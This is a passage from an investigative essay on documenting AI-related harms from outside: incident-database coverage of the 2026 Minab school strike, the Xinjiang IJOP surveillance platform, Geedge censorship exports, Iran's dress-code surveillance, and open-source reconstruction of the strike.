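| *Palantir AI System* | "directly contributed to a lethal strike" | No figure for the school | Incident |
| *Claude AI Implicated* | "reportedly involved" | Around 120 children | Incident |

The tolls add up to at least 460 deaths for a strike that killed about 175 people. The four descriptions of AI's role range from rumoured involvement to definite cause.

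As of March 19, 2026, the first entry contradicted itself. Its summary attributed the deaths to an AI system, reportedly Claude, but the explanation of its label said that "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The OECD's published method suggests how this could happen. AIM's models write the summary using only the three articles from the highest-ranked outlets, but every article in the group counts toward the label.

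Here the group held six Italian articles, and the models classified only one of them as reporting the deaths. The rest were about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or AI companies' policies on weapons. The models classified three articles as hazards, two as background and one as an incident, so the entry was classified as a hazard by vote. The entry's explanation is identical to the one for an article about the court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but its summary evidently drew on the article about the strike. Neither the explanation nor the summary describes Minab well, because people certainly died there and AI's part in their deaths is uncertain.

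Other entries may cover the strike without naming it. OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), dated March 5, blames "algorithmic errors" for wrongful strikes on civilian sites in general. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), dated May 2, attributes more than 160 deaths in Iran, probably those at the school, to a reported recognition error, but its explanation begins with software for finding underwater mines.

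AIM's four-day window for adding articles probably explains some of these late entries. Its duplicate check could still have merged them, but it may fail to match two summaries if one is about Claude, the other is about Maven, and their death tolls differ.

AIM's models write a summary when they add an event, so later findings would not revise it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing the Los Angeles Times, that investigators identified a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data as the central failures. On November 23, 2026, AIM's summary about Project Maven still stated that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the attack.

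The databases also record disputes over the evidence from Minab. In July 2026 President Trump suggested that AI might have generated images of the attack, and AIM logged the remark as a hazard in OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026). A model assigned that label because of the risk that fake images might spread. A more immediate danger is that people will dismiss real ones. In AIID Incident 1493, for example, the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified an authentic photograph of the victims' graveyard as a picture of an unrelated disaster.

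### What the databases promise

The databases' best defence is that they never claimed to be representative. The AI Incident Database was founded on the argument that companies repeat mistakes because nobody keeps a shared record of them. Its model was aviation, where engineers can learn from one crash without knowing how often planes crash. A collection with huge gaps is still useful for that purpose, and Incident 249 at least informs readers who came for other topics, such as chatbots, about the surveillance of Xinjiang.

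The people who run the databases are also open about their limits. Atherton describes the AIID's record as "always a fraction" of what happens. The OECD accepts that AIM probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents. It does not verify the articles, and it marks the summaries as AI-generated. AIM's front page showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on December 5, 2026. The OECD notes on the same page that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which is a reason not to treat the growing total as a measure of growing danger.

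Iradukunda argues that Africa's underrepresentation is "not a failure of the databases", because they can't record what never becomes public. Iradukunda wrote this on the AIID's own blog and thanks two of its editors for comments, so it isn't an independent assessment. The argument is sound for unreported cases but weaker for reported ones. In July 2026, the newest report in Incident 249 was from 2020, although AIM's entries show that journalists had published more since then. A few hours of searching, similar to Atherton's effort on Kosovo, could have improved the incident's record considerably.

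Mengesha and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is plausible for common harms such as scams, but it fails for rare and famous events. AIM's four entries on the school strike all concern one attack in which AI may have erred, so the true number of AI-caused strikes is zero or one, which is less than the supposed lower bound of four.

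A warning about incomplete coverage also does not excuse a record that contradicts itself. The OECD's disclaimer concerns mistakes in other people's articles, but AIM's own models generated both the summary and the explanation that contradicts it. Human editors would probably have noticed, but they are slow. The AIID took three months to add 148 entries, while AIM adds about that many in five days at the OECD's stated average of 30 a day.

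The OECD plans to accept public submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Rulings should make entries more accurate for countries where courts can force the police to explain an arrest. They will add little about Xinjiang. The most useful part of the AIID's entry on Xinjiang is its link to the 2019 Human Rights Watch report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

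## How can a surveillance system be documented from outside the country?

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examines a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to exchange information with a central system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The platform combines data about the region's residents and sends officials the names of people it has flagged as suspicious. The officials investigate them and send some to camps. No independent investigator is known to have examined the platform's servers, but it is one of the best-documented police surveillance systems in any closed region because outsiders published evidence between 2018 and 2025 from tenders, witnesses, a copy of the app, leaked police records and a supplier's emails.

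### Tenders and early witnesses

Even secretive police forces have to buy equipment, and Chinese agencies advertise many of their purchases. From August 2016, the Xinjiang Bureau of Public Security posted procurement notices that named IJOP. These notices provided much of the evidence for *China*, Human Rights Watch's first account of the platform, published in February 2018.

The data sources listed in the notices included cameras, some with face recognition, and "wifi sniffers", which collect the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints would send in number plates and identity card numbers, and some would receive "predictive warnings" in return. The notices also identified the supplier, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC).

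A tender is evidence that the police intend to buy a system, but the system may arrive late or never work, so Human Rights Watch also needed people who had seen the platform running. One interviewee had repeatedly seen its interface in a neighbourhood committee office, where it listed every Uyghur in the district and marked those who were detained or not trusted in different colours. Two others had watched it generate lists of people for the police to round up. A businessman from Ürümqi, the regional capital, shared a form that officials had made him fill in for IJOP, with questions about how often he prayed and whether he had visited any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

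Together, the notices and interviews were good evidence that IJOP was in use and that its lists led to detentions. They contained much less about how names got onto the lists. The most detailed explanation came from a police researcher, who said that officers would visit a person who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser and suddenly bought 15. But the researcher was describing an unnamed "big data platform" in one county, and it isn't certain that this was IJOP.

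Later tenders also don't show how a system is used. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for about $43 million. The contract is worrying because Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how the police were using the system.

Maintenance contracts are better evidence of use, since police have little reason to maintain equipment they have abandoned. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, cites contracts from 2025 to show that American servers and switches still run the police systems that track a family of farmers in Jiangsu province. The AP drew on more than 4,000 procurement bids from ChinaFile, a magazine published by the non-profit Asia Society. *How the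 AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) adds that similar public records are becoming harder to get inside China.

### Taking the police app apart

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the IJOP app in early 2018. The app was publicly available at the time, according to Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang, China* (2019), so getting it may not have required a source inside the police. In late 2018 Cure53, a Berlin security company, spent ten days examining the app for the organisation and described its methods in *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018).

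Programmers usually write Android apps in a language that people can read, such as Java. A compiler turns this source code into compact instructions for the phone and packs them into a single file with the app's images and text. A decompiler imperfectly reverses the translation. The programmers' comments disappear, and many variables get meaningless names such as "localObject1". But the names of screens and database tables often survive, along with menu options and messages to the user. In the IJOP app, a table of personal information had columns for blood type, height, political status and "religious atmosphere".

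It is hard to tell from code alone what an officer would see, so Cure53 rebuilt the app to let a researcher open its screens with typed commands, without a police username and password. It also made an English version. The researchers did not connect to the police servers, partly because they didn't want to alert the people who ran them. As a result, some screens opened without data and others failed to open, and for those they had to rely on the code. Human Rights Watch showed the resulting screenshots to a person familiar with the real app, who recognised it.

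Officers used the app mainly to collect personal information, report anything they found suspicious, and carry out "investigative missions" that the central platform sent them. These missions reveal the most about whom the authorities distrusted. A mission could concern a phone that had dropped off the network, a household that had used an "unusual" amount of electricity, or a driver buying petrol for a car registered to somebody else. The officer investigated, chose an explanation from a menu (such as "renovation" for electricity use), and reported whether the police should look further.

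Officers also recorded whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. In some situations, such as a stop on the street, the app asked whether the person belonged to one of 36 "person types". These included people who had stopped using smartphones, people who did not socialise with their neighbours, and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Human Rights Watch could not open the page that listed these types and found them in the source code instead.

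The closest link to detention is in the code for "matched" people, those recognised at a checkpoint by their identity card, phone or face. The code lists three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. For an immediate arrest, it appears to check whether the officer has ticked a box and, if not, to produce a message asking for confirmation that the arrest has taken place. Cure53 found signs that headquarters issued these orders, though officers might have been able to change them.

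Cure53 graded its 24 findings by certainty, labelling three "proven", one "evident", 15 "assumed" because the wider context was unknown, and five "unclear". The scale is a little awkward because grading evidence of human rights violations mixes a technical question with a legal one. Security engineers are well placed to establish that an app has a field for blood type, but whether the police may lawfully ask for it is a question for lawyers. Cure53 left the final judgement to others.

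An app can also contain code that it never uses. Some of the app's code referred to searching the contents of books, so Human Rights Watch asked whether officers could scan books and check them against a list of banned titles. Cure53 found no part of the app that used this code, and its name suggests that it came with a common barcode-reading library.

Similar leftover code led to a public correction. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app compared faces with identity photographs using Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. Megvii replied that the Face++ account in the code had never been active, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the code did not work. The app did have a function for comparing faces, so the report was wrong only about whose technology it was. That error matters a great deal if a government is considering sanctions against the supplier.

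A rule may have existed even if it does not appear in the app. Cure53 found no list of the 26 sensitive countries there, even though the businessman's form had asked about them. The list may have been on the server, or the app may have referred to the countries by code numbers. The app therefore shows what the police asked officers to enter and what alerts they could receive, but Human Rights Watch said the way the server chose whom to flag remained "largely a black box".

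The software also cannot show how carefully officers did the work. An official who carried out IJOP checks told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that there were too many to do properly. Officials would visit a villager whom the system had lost track of, ask whether he had been working in the fields, and enter his "yes" in the app. Someone who had seen only the app's detailed menus would probably have imagined a much more thorough investigation.

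### A week in June 2017

The China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published in November 2019, were the first leaked records to give figures for the platform's results. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's confidential *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from June 19 to 25, 2017. In that week the platform notified local governments of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention.

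The last column below is calculated from the bulletin's figures.

| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | Share sent or detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Total given in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

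The numbers are not entirely consistent. The prefectures' figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. The bulletin also lists 2,096 people under preventive surveillance and 5,508 whom officials were temporarily unable to detain, but the four outcomes together cover only 23,993 people. Errors in the original or the English translation could explain these discrepancies, which are too small to change the main finding that officials sent away or detained about two-thirds of the people the platform flagged.

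A flagged person in Hotan prefecture was almost three times as likely to be sent away or detained as one in Kizilsu prefecture. The platform may have flagged different kinds of people in the two places, but local officials probably also had considerable discretion. The bulletin orders them to choose a response based on each person's tags and how dangerous each tag was. It also reports problems with the checks, including people who had moved and identity documents that belonged to the dead.

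"Education and training" is the authorities' own phrase, and the bulletin alone doesn't prove that anyone was locked up. Evidence of confinement comes from other documents in the same leak. According to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), Adrian Zenz, a researcher who reviewed them, told reporters that they contained plans for locking "students" in their dormitories and keeping them for at least a year.

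James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the files matched official templates completely. The bulletin is therefore strong evidence of what happened in four prefectures in one week. Multiplying its figures by 52 would not give a reliable annual total, because a week near the start of a mass campaign may not have been typical.

### From totals to people

The bulletin contains no detainees' names, so it can't link the platform to any particular person, but the Aksu List can. It is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, and an anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018. The spreadsheet is titled "List of IJOP Trainees", and its columns include each person's detention date, the reason for the detention, and the batch in which IJOP picked them out.

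One entry concerns a woman whom Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) calls Ms. T. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry gave their length to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number, and Ms. T's sister answered. She said police had interrogated Ms. T around the time the list recorded her detention, and had asked specifically about the sister abroad.

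This is about as close as outsiders have come to establishing all three parts of a case. The police detained Ms. T, they were using IJOP, and their own record lists the platform's flag as the reason. Her sister's account independently supports that record. But most entries on the list have no such confirmation. Members of the Uyghur diaspora recognised 18 names as close relatives, and two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched a government blacklist. Human Rights Watch searched a database of court verdicts for 20 people whose crimes the list named and found none of them, though the database is far from complete.

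About 10 percent of the people on the list were detained for "terrorism" or "extremism", and the authorities accused none of them of violence. Most of them were related to somebody who had downloaded or shared forbidden material, or who had been detained on the same grounds.

It is harder to say what would have happened without IJOP. The official who described the rushed checks also said that local authorities had quotas for arrests and began to fill them "randomly" with drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Six former officers and administrators, including Kalbinur Sidik, a building head, also described quotas to the AP. If officials had to detain a certain number of people, the platform may have affected who went to the camps more than how many did. That would be enough to make IJOP a cause of Ms. T's detention, but it would be a mistake to attribute the size of the whole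 campaign to software.

A much larger leak shows the platform in everyday use. The Intercept's *Revealed* describes a police database from Ürümqi with nearly 250 million rows, including reports, phone records and minutes of neighbourhood meetings. In one case, IJOP ordered an investigation of a chat group for travellers because many of its members were relatives of prisoners. Police rounded up one man who had never heard of the group. They recorded that they had no suspicion of him, but confiscated his phone and had the community monitor him, apparently because of his sister's religious activities five months earlier.

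In one week, police in a single Ürümqi precinct searched 2,057 people with a device that downloads the contents of phones and ran face recognition checks on 935. They found no suspects. Checks like these would probably never appear in a list of detainees, and only the police's own reports show how many people were checked.

The database also contains code for generating reports on phone recordings, photographs and social media accounts. Much of the data this code refers to was missing from the 52 gigabytes of leaked police files, so The Intercept could not confirm that the police had collected it, just as finding a function in an app does not show that it was used.

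The Xinjiang Police Files, which Zenz and a group of news organisations published in May 2022, came from police computers in two counties. They include photographs of more than 2,800 detainees. The photographs are more persuasive evidence of detention than any spreadsheet, and relatives abroad could recognise the faces. But they don't show whether someone was detained because a computer flagged them, a neighbour reported them or police had to meet an arrest quota.

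### The supplier's emails

The AP's investigation also used evidence from inside Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm, including more than 20,000 emails and a copy of the firm's software. The AP interviewed 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers as well. Landasoft's program compiled dossiers from a central police database and tagged people with labels such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned them, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain.

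Emails can reveal mistakes that victims and tenders would not. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people the system had classed as high-risk could be released. Those people had no way of knowing about the bug. A former police officer told the AP that cameras often misidentified people, which he discovered by checking their identity cards. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government and now lives in Germany, said superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie".

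Some former residents could link the platform to what had happened to them. Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, said that IJOP flagged her in February 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he saw her name in the system. Guards later told her and other detainees that because IJOP had listed them, there was nothing to explain.

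Human Rights Watch identified CETC's subsidiary as the supplier of IJOP and another CETC company as the developer of the app, while Kang reports that Landasoft's software powered the platform. Both accounts can be true if Landasoft supplied one component of a larger system, but the published evidence does not make clear how the companies divided the work. The Ürümqi database was also a Landasoft product, and Yael Grauer, the freelance journalist who wrote The Intercept's story about it, also obtained the material that started the AP's investigation. The two leaks may therefore be less independent than they appear.

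The most detailed records of how police used IJOP date from about 2016 to 2019, so they can't establish how the platform selects people today.

### How much of IJOP was machine learning?

Human Rights Watch found that much of IJOP, which the Chinese authorities promoted as a sophisticated predictive system, seemed to consist of simple "if a, then b" rules. For example, if the person driving a car is not its registered owner, the platform sends an officer to investigate. A programmer writes a rule like this directly, whereas a machine learning system derives patterns from examples.

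The leaked bulletins also look like the results of fixed rules. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had obtained foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. An ordinary database search could produce either list. The risk scores that the AP describes could be calculated by hand, since they were often on a 100-point scale with deductions for things such as growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

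Machine learning is much better documented in the equipment that recognises people. A leaked screenshot from a police phone shows a face recognition search with five possible matches, the top one rated 95.58 percent likely to be correct. The instruction beside the result was to arrest the man immediately if he was the right person, and otherwise to collect information. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the Ürümqi files, concluded from the number of face scans that police were using AI "to a significant extent". He also pointed to the growing number of alerts from IJOP, but this is weaker evidence of machine learning because fixed rules can generate any number of alerts.

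The central server remains the main uncertainty. Researchers linked to CETC and the police had published work on predictive algorithms, including a study of unusual electricity use, and in 2017 their institutions opened a joint laboratory in Ürümqi. They clearly wanted more advanced methods, but nobody outside the country has shown that such methods were used to choose the people on the Aksu List.

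Whether Ms. T's detention counts as an AI-enabled harm therefore depends partly on how broadly AI is defined. It counts if AI includes any automated system that singles people out. If AI has to learn from data, her case is doubtful, even though it is the best documented. A wrongful arrest after a face match would easily count under either definition. The monitor's models classified the event as an incident, and their explanation in OECD's *US Tech Firms' AI Systems Enable Mass Surveillance and Human Rights Abuses* (2025), the entry for the AP's investigation, treats the systems as AI with little discussion of the definition.

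The distinction matters for preventing harms as well as counting them. Restricting exports of advanced chips might limit face recognition across thousands of cameras, but it would do little to stop police from searching phone records for foreign calls.

### The Chinese government's reply

In 2019 the Chinese government called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", and its embassy in London denied that there were any detention camps in Xinjiang. These denials have become harder to defend as more records have emerged. The Aksu List, the Ürümqi database and the Landasoft emails all refer to people the authorities flagged, sorted and detained, and former officials describe the same process. In its assessment of Xinjiang, the UN human rights office also judged documents it had examined "likely to be authentic" because they showed strong signs of official origin (OHCHR (2022)).

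The Xinjiang government gave the AP a different answer in 2025. It said that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects people's privacy and legal rights, and does not target any ethnicity. It also said that Western countries use similar technology. The government therefore no longer disputes that the surveillance exists, but it does dispute what the surveillance is for and whom it targets.

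The app partly supports the claim about ethnicity. Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, and that the platform seemed to collect data on everyone in the region. But the leaked records contradict the claim. The Ürümqi database had a marker that grouped Uyghurs with terrorists and former convicts, and no marker for Han Chinese, the country's majority. The claim about terrorism also fits the records poorly, since few people on the Aksu List were accused of anything connected with terrorism.

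The companies that built the platform have been less forthcoming. CETC did not answer repeated calls or an email about the Aksu findings, according to South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*, and Landasoft did not respond to the AP.

### Geedge and the export of censorship

In September 2025 a group of human rights organisations and news outlets published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells systems for monitoring and censoring internet traffic. The group included Amnesty International and InterSecLab, a digital forensics research organisation. The files describe work for clients in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and projects in China, including in Xinjiang.

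Geedge's main product sits inside a telecom network and inspects the data passing through it. Its operators can block websites, detect VPNs and monitor what particular customers do online. The leaked files include technical documents and internal work records. These are much better evidence of use than a tender because they show engineers dealing with faults in systems they had already installed. The files also let investigators study Geedge's work in several countries at once without needing sources in each.

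Some of the documents used code names for client countries, so researchers had to work out which country each name referred to. For Pakistan, Amnesty also compared the files with commercial trade records, which are independent of the leak. If a shipment appears in both, a forger would have had to know about it or guess it by chance.

The leak is less informative about harm to individuals. It can show that a government could see who used a VPN, but it contains no entry like Ms. T's that links a flagged connection to a detention. The role of AI is also limited, since machine learning can help to recognise encrypted VPN traffic from its patterns, but blocking a known website requires only a list. The Geedge files are therefore strong evidence that the surveillance equipment was in use, but weaker evidence that AI helped to put anybody in prison.

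### Iran's dress code

Iran has an incentive to publicise some of its surveillance, because women who think cameras can identify them may be more likely to obey the compulsory dress code. In April 2023 its police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women without headscarves. Announcements like this are useful evidence of intent, but they are less reliable evidence of what the cameras can do, because the police benefit if women overestimate them.

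The UN Human Rights Council set up an independent fact-finding mission on Iran in November 2022, after Jina Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police. Iran did not let the mission enter, so the mission relied on interviews with victims and witnesses, documents and other material it could examine from abroad. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal conviction requires.

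The mission's March 2025 report described face recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran, and drones used to watch for violations in the capital and in southern Iran. It also described Nazer, an app that lets the police and approved members of the public report women for not covering their hair. A user enters a car's number plate with the time and place, and the system warns the car's registered owner. Police can impound the car if the owner ignores the warnings.

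These warnings are unusually easy to collect as evidence because the authorities send them to the people they accuse. A woman can keep the message, photograph the notice that her car has been impounded, and send both abroad. In Xinjiang, the equivalent record was in a police spreadsheet, which outsiders could see only after someone leaked it.

But a warning doesn't necessarily show who or what reported the car. If a person entered the number plate in Nazer, the penalty may not have involved AI. Face recognition at a university gate does involve AI, but its presence alone doesn't establish that a particular student was punished because of a match. As in Xinjiang, the penalties are easier to document than AI's role in them.

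The mission's method also depends on people in Iran being able to reach investigators. The 2026 communications blackout made that much harder, when the police had many more people to identify because of the uprising.

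## How can an attack be reconstructed without visiting the site?

The communications blackout that made it hard for the UN mission to reach Iranian witnesses also obscured the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war, which hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike came on February 28, the first day of the air campaign, when internet traffic in the country fell by 98 percent. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) explains that the organisation could not safely speak to witnesses or the families of the dead.

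Investigators abroad used videos from social media, footage and photographs from Iranian state media, and satellite images. Within two weeks they had worked out where the missiles landed, roughly when, what type at least one was, and how long the school had been walled off from the naval base beside it, but counting the dead took much longer.

### Place and time

The most important clip, which came from the semi-official Iranian news agency Mehr on March 8, shows a missile coming down on the Revolutionary Guard navy's compound next to the school. The open-source research group Bellingcat was the first to geolocate it, or work out where the camera was by matching the footage to maps or satellite images. The group compared trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables by eye, according to PolitiFact. One tree or pole proves little, but the same objects are very unlikely to occur in the same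 arrangement in two places. *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), an NPR report published by GBH, adds that a sign at the entrance to a clinic in the compound also matched.

Reuters also checked the location and published the camera's coordinates in *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). They are about 470 metres south of the school's position as given by Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war. Publishing coordinates is good practice because any reader with a free satellite map can repeat the comparison.

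Reuters dated the clip using earlier and later imagery of the site. A satellite image from the morning of February 28 showed intact buildings where the missile would land, and verified footage from after the strike showed the damage, so the missile must have arrived in between. Bellingcat also estimated the time of day from shadows. Once researchers know where a camera was and which way it faced, the direction of a pole's shadow indicates the time.

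The same approach narrows down when the school was attacked. Human Rights Watch found the school intact in an image from 10:23 a.m., and the first video of the attack appeared online at 11:47. Iranian officials put the strike at 10:45, but Airwars collected accounts that point to a later time. An injured teacher remembered the first missile at about 11:16. A mother said that the school rang her at 11:08 and that her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck.

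Both times fall inside the window, so the satellite image can't show which is right. The later one fits better with the first social media reports, which the New York Times dated to shortly after 11:30, although the blackout may have delayed them. Bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, so the teachers had either a little over an hour or about an hour and a half to empty the school.

### The missile

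*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) identifies the missile in the Mehr video, from its wings and large squared fins, as very likely an American Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile. Two weapons analysts told Reuters much the same. One of them, Joost Oliemans, saw no plausible alternative and said that neither Israel nor Iran operates a similar missile. Japan, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have Tomahawks, but none was fighting in Iran. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said on March 2 that the US Navy had fired Tomahawks in southern Iran on the first day.

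That is strong evidence that the United States hit the naval compound. But the missile in the video did not hit the school, and smoke was already rising from the direction of the school when the missile landed. The evidence about the school is less direct and depends mainly on the pattern of damage.

NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) was the first report to show that the school was one of several buildings hit. Human Rights Watch then found that munitions had directly struck at least eight structures, and that some had entered through the roofs and left small round holes. Amnesty measured 74 metres between the school and the nearest other building struck. A single stray missile is unlikely to have hit the school while others hit separate buildings so precisely. The school was therefore almost certainly on a list of targets, whatever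 the attackers believed it to be.

Published counts of the buildings hit differ less than they seem to. AP counted at least five and NPR seven. Human Rights Watch, using a sharper image from March 4, counted eight direct hits, two probable hits, and 14 damaged buildings in all. An investigator who counts scorched roofs will get a higher number than one who counts only points of impact.

Missile fragments are the other physical evidence. Specialists at the Open Source Munitions Portal, a project that Airwars runs with the consultancy Armament Research Services, identified fragments in photographs from the site as parts of a Tomahawk. Such photographs can establish the type of missile, but where each piece fell in the compound is harder to determine. Amnesty looked at similar pictures from Iranian state television but would not say what kind of weapon had hit the school. The number of missiles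 that hit the school is also uncertain. Several survivors remember two, Iran's education ministry reported three, and AP could not verify any figure when it published its reconstruction in July.

### The wall

The school building once belonged to the naval base. The date it was separated from the base matters because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. The mistake is harder to excuse the longer the school had been separate.

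An investigator can date a wall by finding the last archived image without it and the first image with it. NPR put the construction between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty compared an image from October 20, 2013 with one from October 28, 2016, which shows new walls around the school and three new gates to the street. Human Rights Watch reviewed about 40 images from the past 25 years and narrowed the period to February to September 2016. It also found that two watchtowers near the school had disappeared that year.

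Reuters, however, reported that the building was already walled off by mid-2015. This conflicts with Human Rights Watch's dates, unless the two were describing different walls. Whichever date is right, the wall had been there for more than nine years when the missiles hit.

The wall alone didn't show that the building was a school, so investigators also looked for signs of pupils. The lines of a football pitch had appeared in the yard by August 2017, and murals were visible on the outer walls by 2018. Amnesty found people outside the entrances in two images taken on school days between 2023 and 2025. Reuters found dozens of photographs of the children on the school's website and matched the yard in the photographs to the yard in videos from after the strike. Amnesty could not determine exactly when the building became a school, but the evidence that it was one in February 2026 is overwhelming.

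### Counting the dead

State media first reported five deaths. *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), by the Kurdish human rights group Hengaw, records that the official figure then rose to 24, 40, 53, 65, 85 and, by that evening, 108.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | State media and officials | 5, rising to 108 |
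| March 1 | Prosecutor of Minab | 148 |
| March 4 | State media | 168 |
| By March 11 | Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 |
| April 9 | Prosecutor of Minab | 156 |
| October 8 | Airwars | 157–168 |

Death tolls usually rise as rescuers dig, but this one fell in April. The condition of the bodies probably explains much of the drop. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 percent of them could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. If rescuers had counted some children's remains more than once, the early totals would have been too high. The prosecutor said only that the new figure followed "detailed investigations".

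The totals also differ in whom they include. The prosecutor's 156 consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Some reports gave 168 as the total number of people killed, while others gave it as the number of children killed. A CNN report that KEYT carried in July gave 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people, probably because someone had mistaken the total for the number of children.

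Agreement between sources did little to protect against error. On March 17, a member of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran said the mission had credible reports supporting Iran's toll, then 168. About three weeks later, Iran's own prosecutor cut that figure by 12. The figure of 175, which CJR and many other outlets used, is probably also too high.

Names are better evidence than totals because other people can check them. In the first week, Human Rights Watch reviewed a list of 57 names from the local governor's office and found 25 more in a list from Iran's gymnastics federation and in pictures of coffins and body bags. At least 63 of these 82 people appeared to be children. Human Rights Watch also watched the town cemetery from above. Workers began to prepare the ground there on March 1, and at least 100 new graves appeared, but the organization could not confirm that all of them were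 for people killed at the school.

Airwars researchers spent months checking the names. They searched local news, Instagram, Telegram and Iranian social networks for tributes and interviews, and rebuilt family trees to link siblings, cousins and parents. Because the prosecutor's list came from a government, they did not accept it as sufficient evidence and looked for an independent source for each person. They initially found one for 152 of the 156. They listed a 12-year-old girl and a nine-year-old boy whom they could not confirm, but left both out of the minimum count.

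By October Airwars had a minimum count of 157 people, all named, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its upper figure of 168 includes people who may already be on the list under another name. In July, two boys whom Airwars had recorded only as an injured girl's brother and cousin turned out to be on the list already. They had counted only towards the upper figure, so the minimum didn't change.

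The list may still include one boy twice, as Amirali Jadavi, aged eight, and as Amir Ali Jadavi, whose age is unknown. A paragraph on the same page also still gives the old minimum of 152. Outsiders can find problems like these because Airwars publishes the names and its reasoning, which they couldn't do if they had only a round number from a ministry.

To learn about the victims, AP interviewed a resident of Minab who was in touch with several families, and checked the resident's accounts against available victim lists and human rights groups' chronologies. Most of AP's sources asked for anonymity because they feared retribution, and the authorities had reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media. Amnesty's sources said officials also put pressure on families by withholding children's remains until after a state funeral with Shia prayers, although some of the families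 were Sunni.

The names also show that boys died in the attack, as the exile news site IranWire pointed out. Iranian officials had called the building a girls' school, and most of the world's press repeated that description. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above.

### How Planet Labs closed its archive

Much of this work depended on Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land once a day. Human Rights Watch used Planet's images from March 4 for both the school and the cemetery. Two days later, the company began restricting access.

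Planet first delayed the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. It then extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates the note telling customers of this change to March 9, while CJR dates it to March 11. On April 4, at the US government's request, Planet began indefinitely withholding images taken since about March 9. Planet said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

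SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that the archive reopened in early July. Planet released about 250,000 images taken since March 9, showing damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*. If the missiles had hit the school on March 10 instead of February 28, investigators might have waited almost four months for Planet's images of it.

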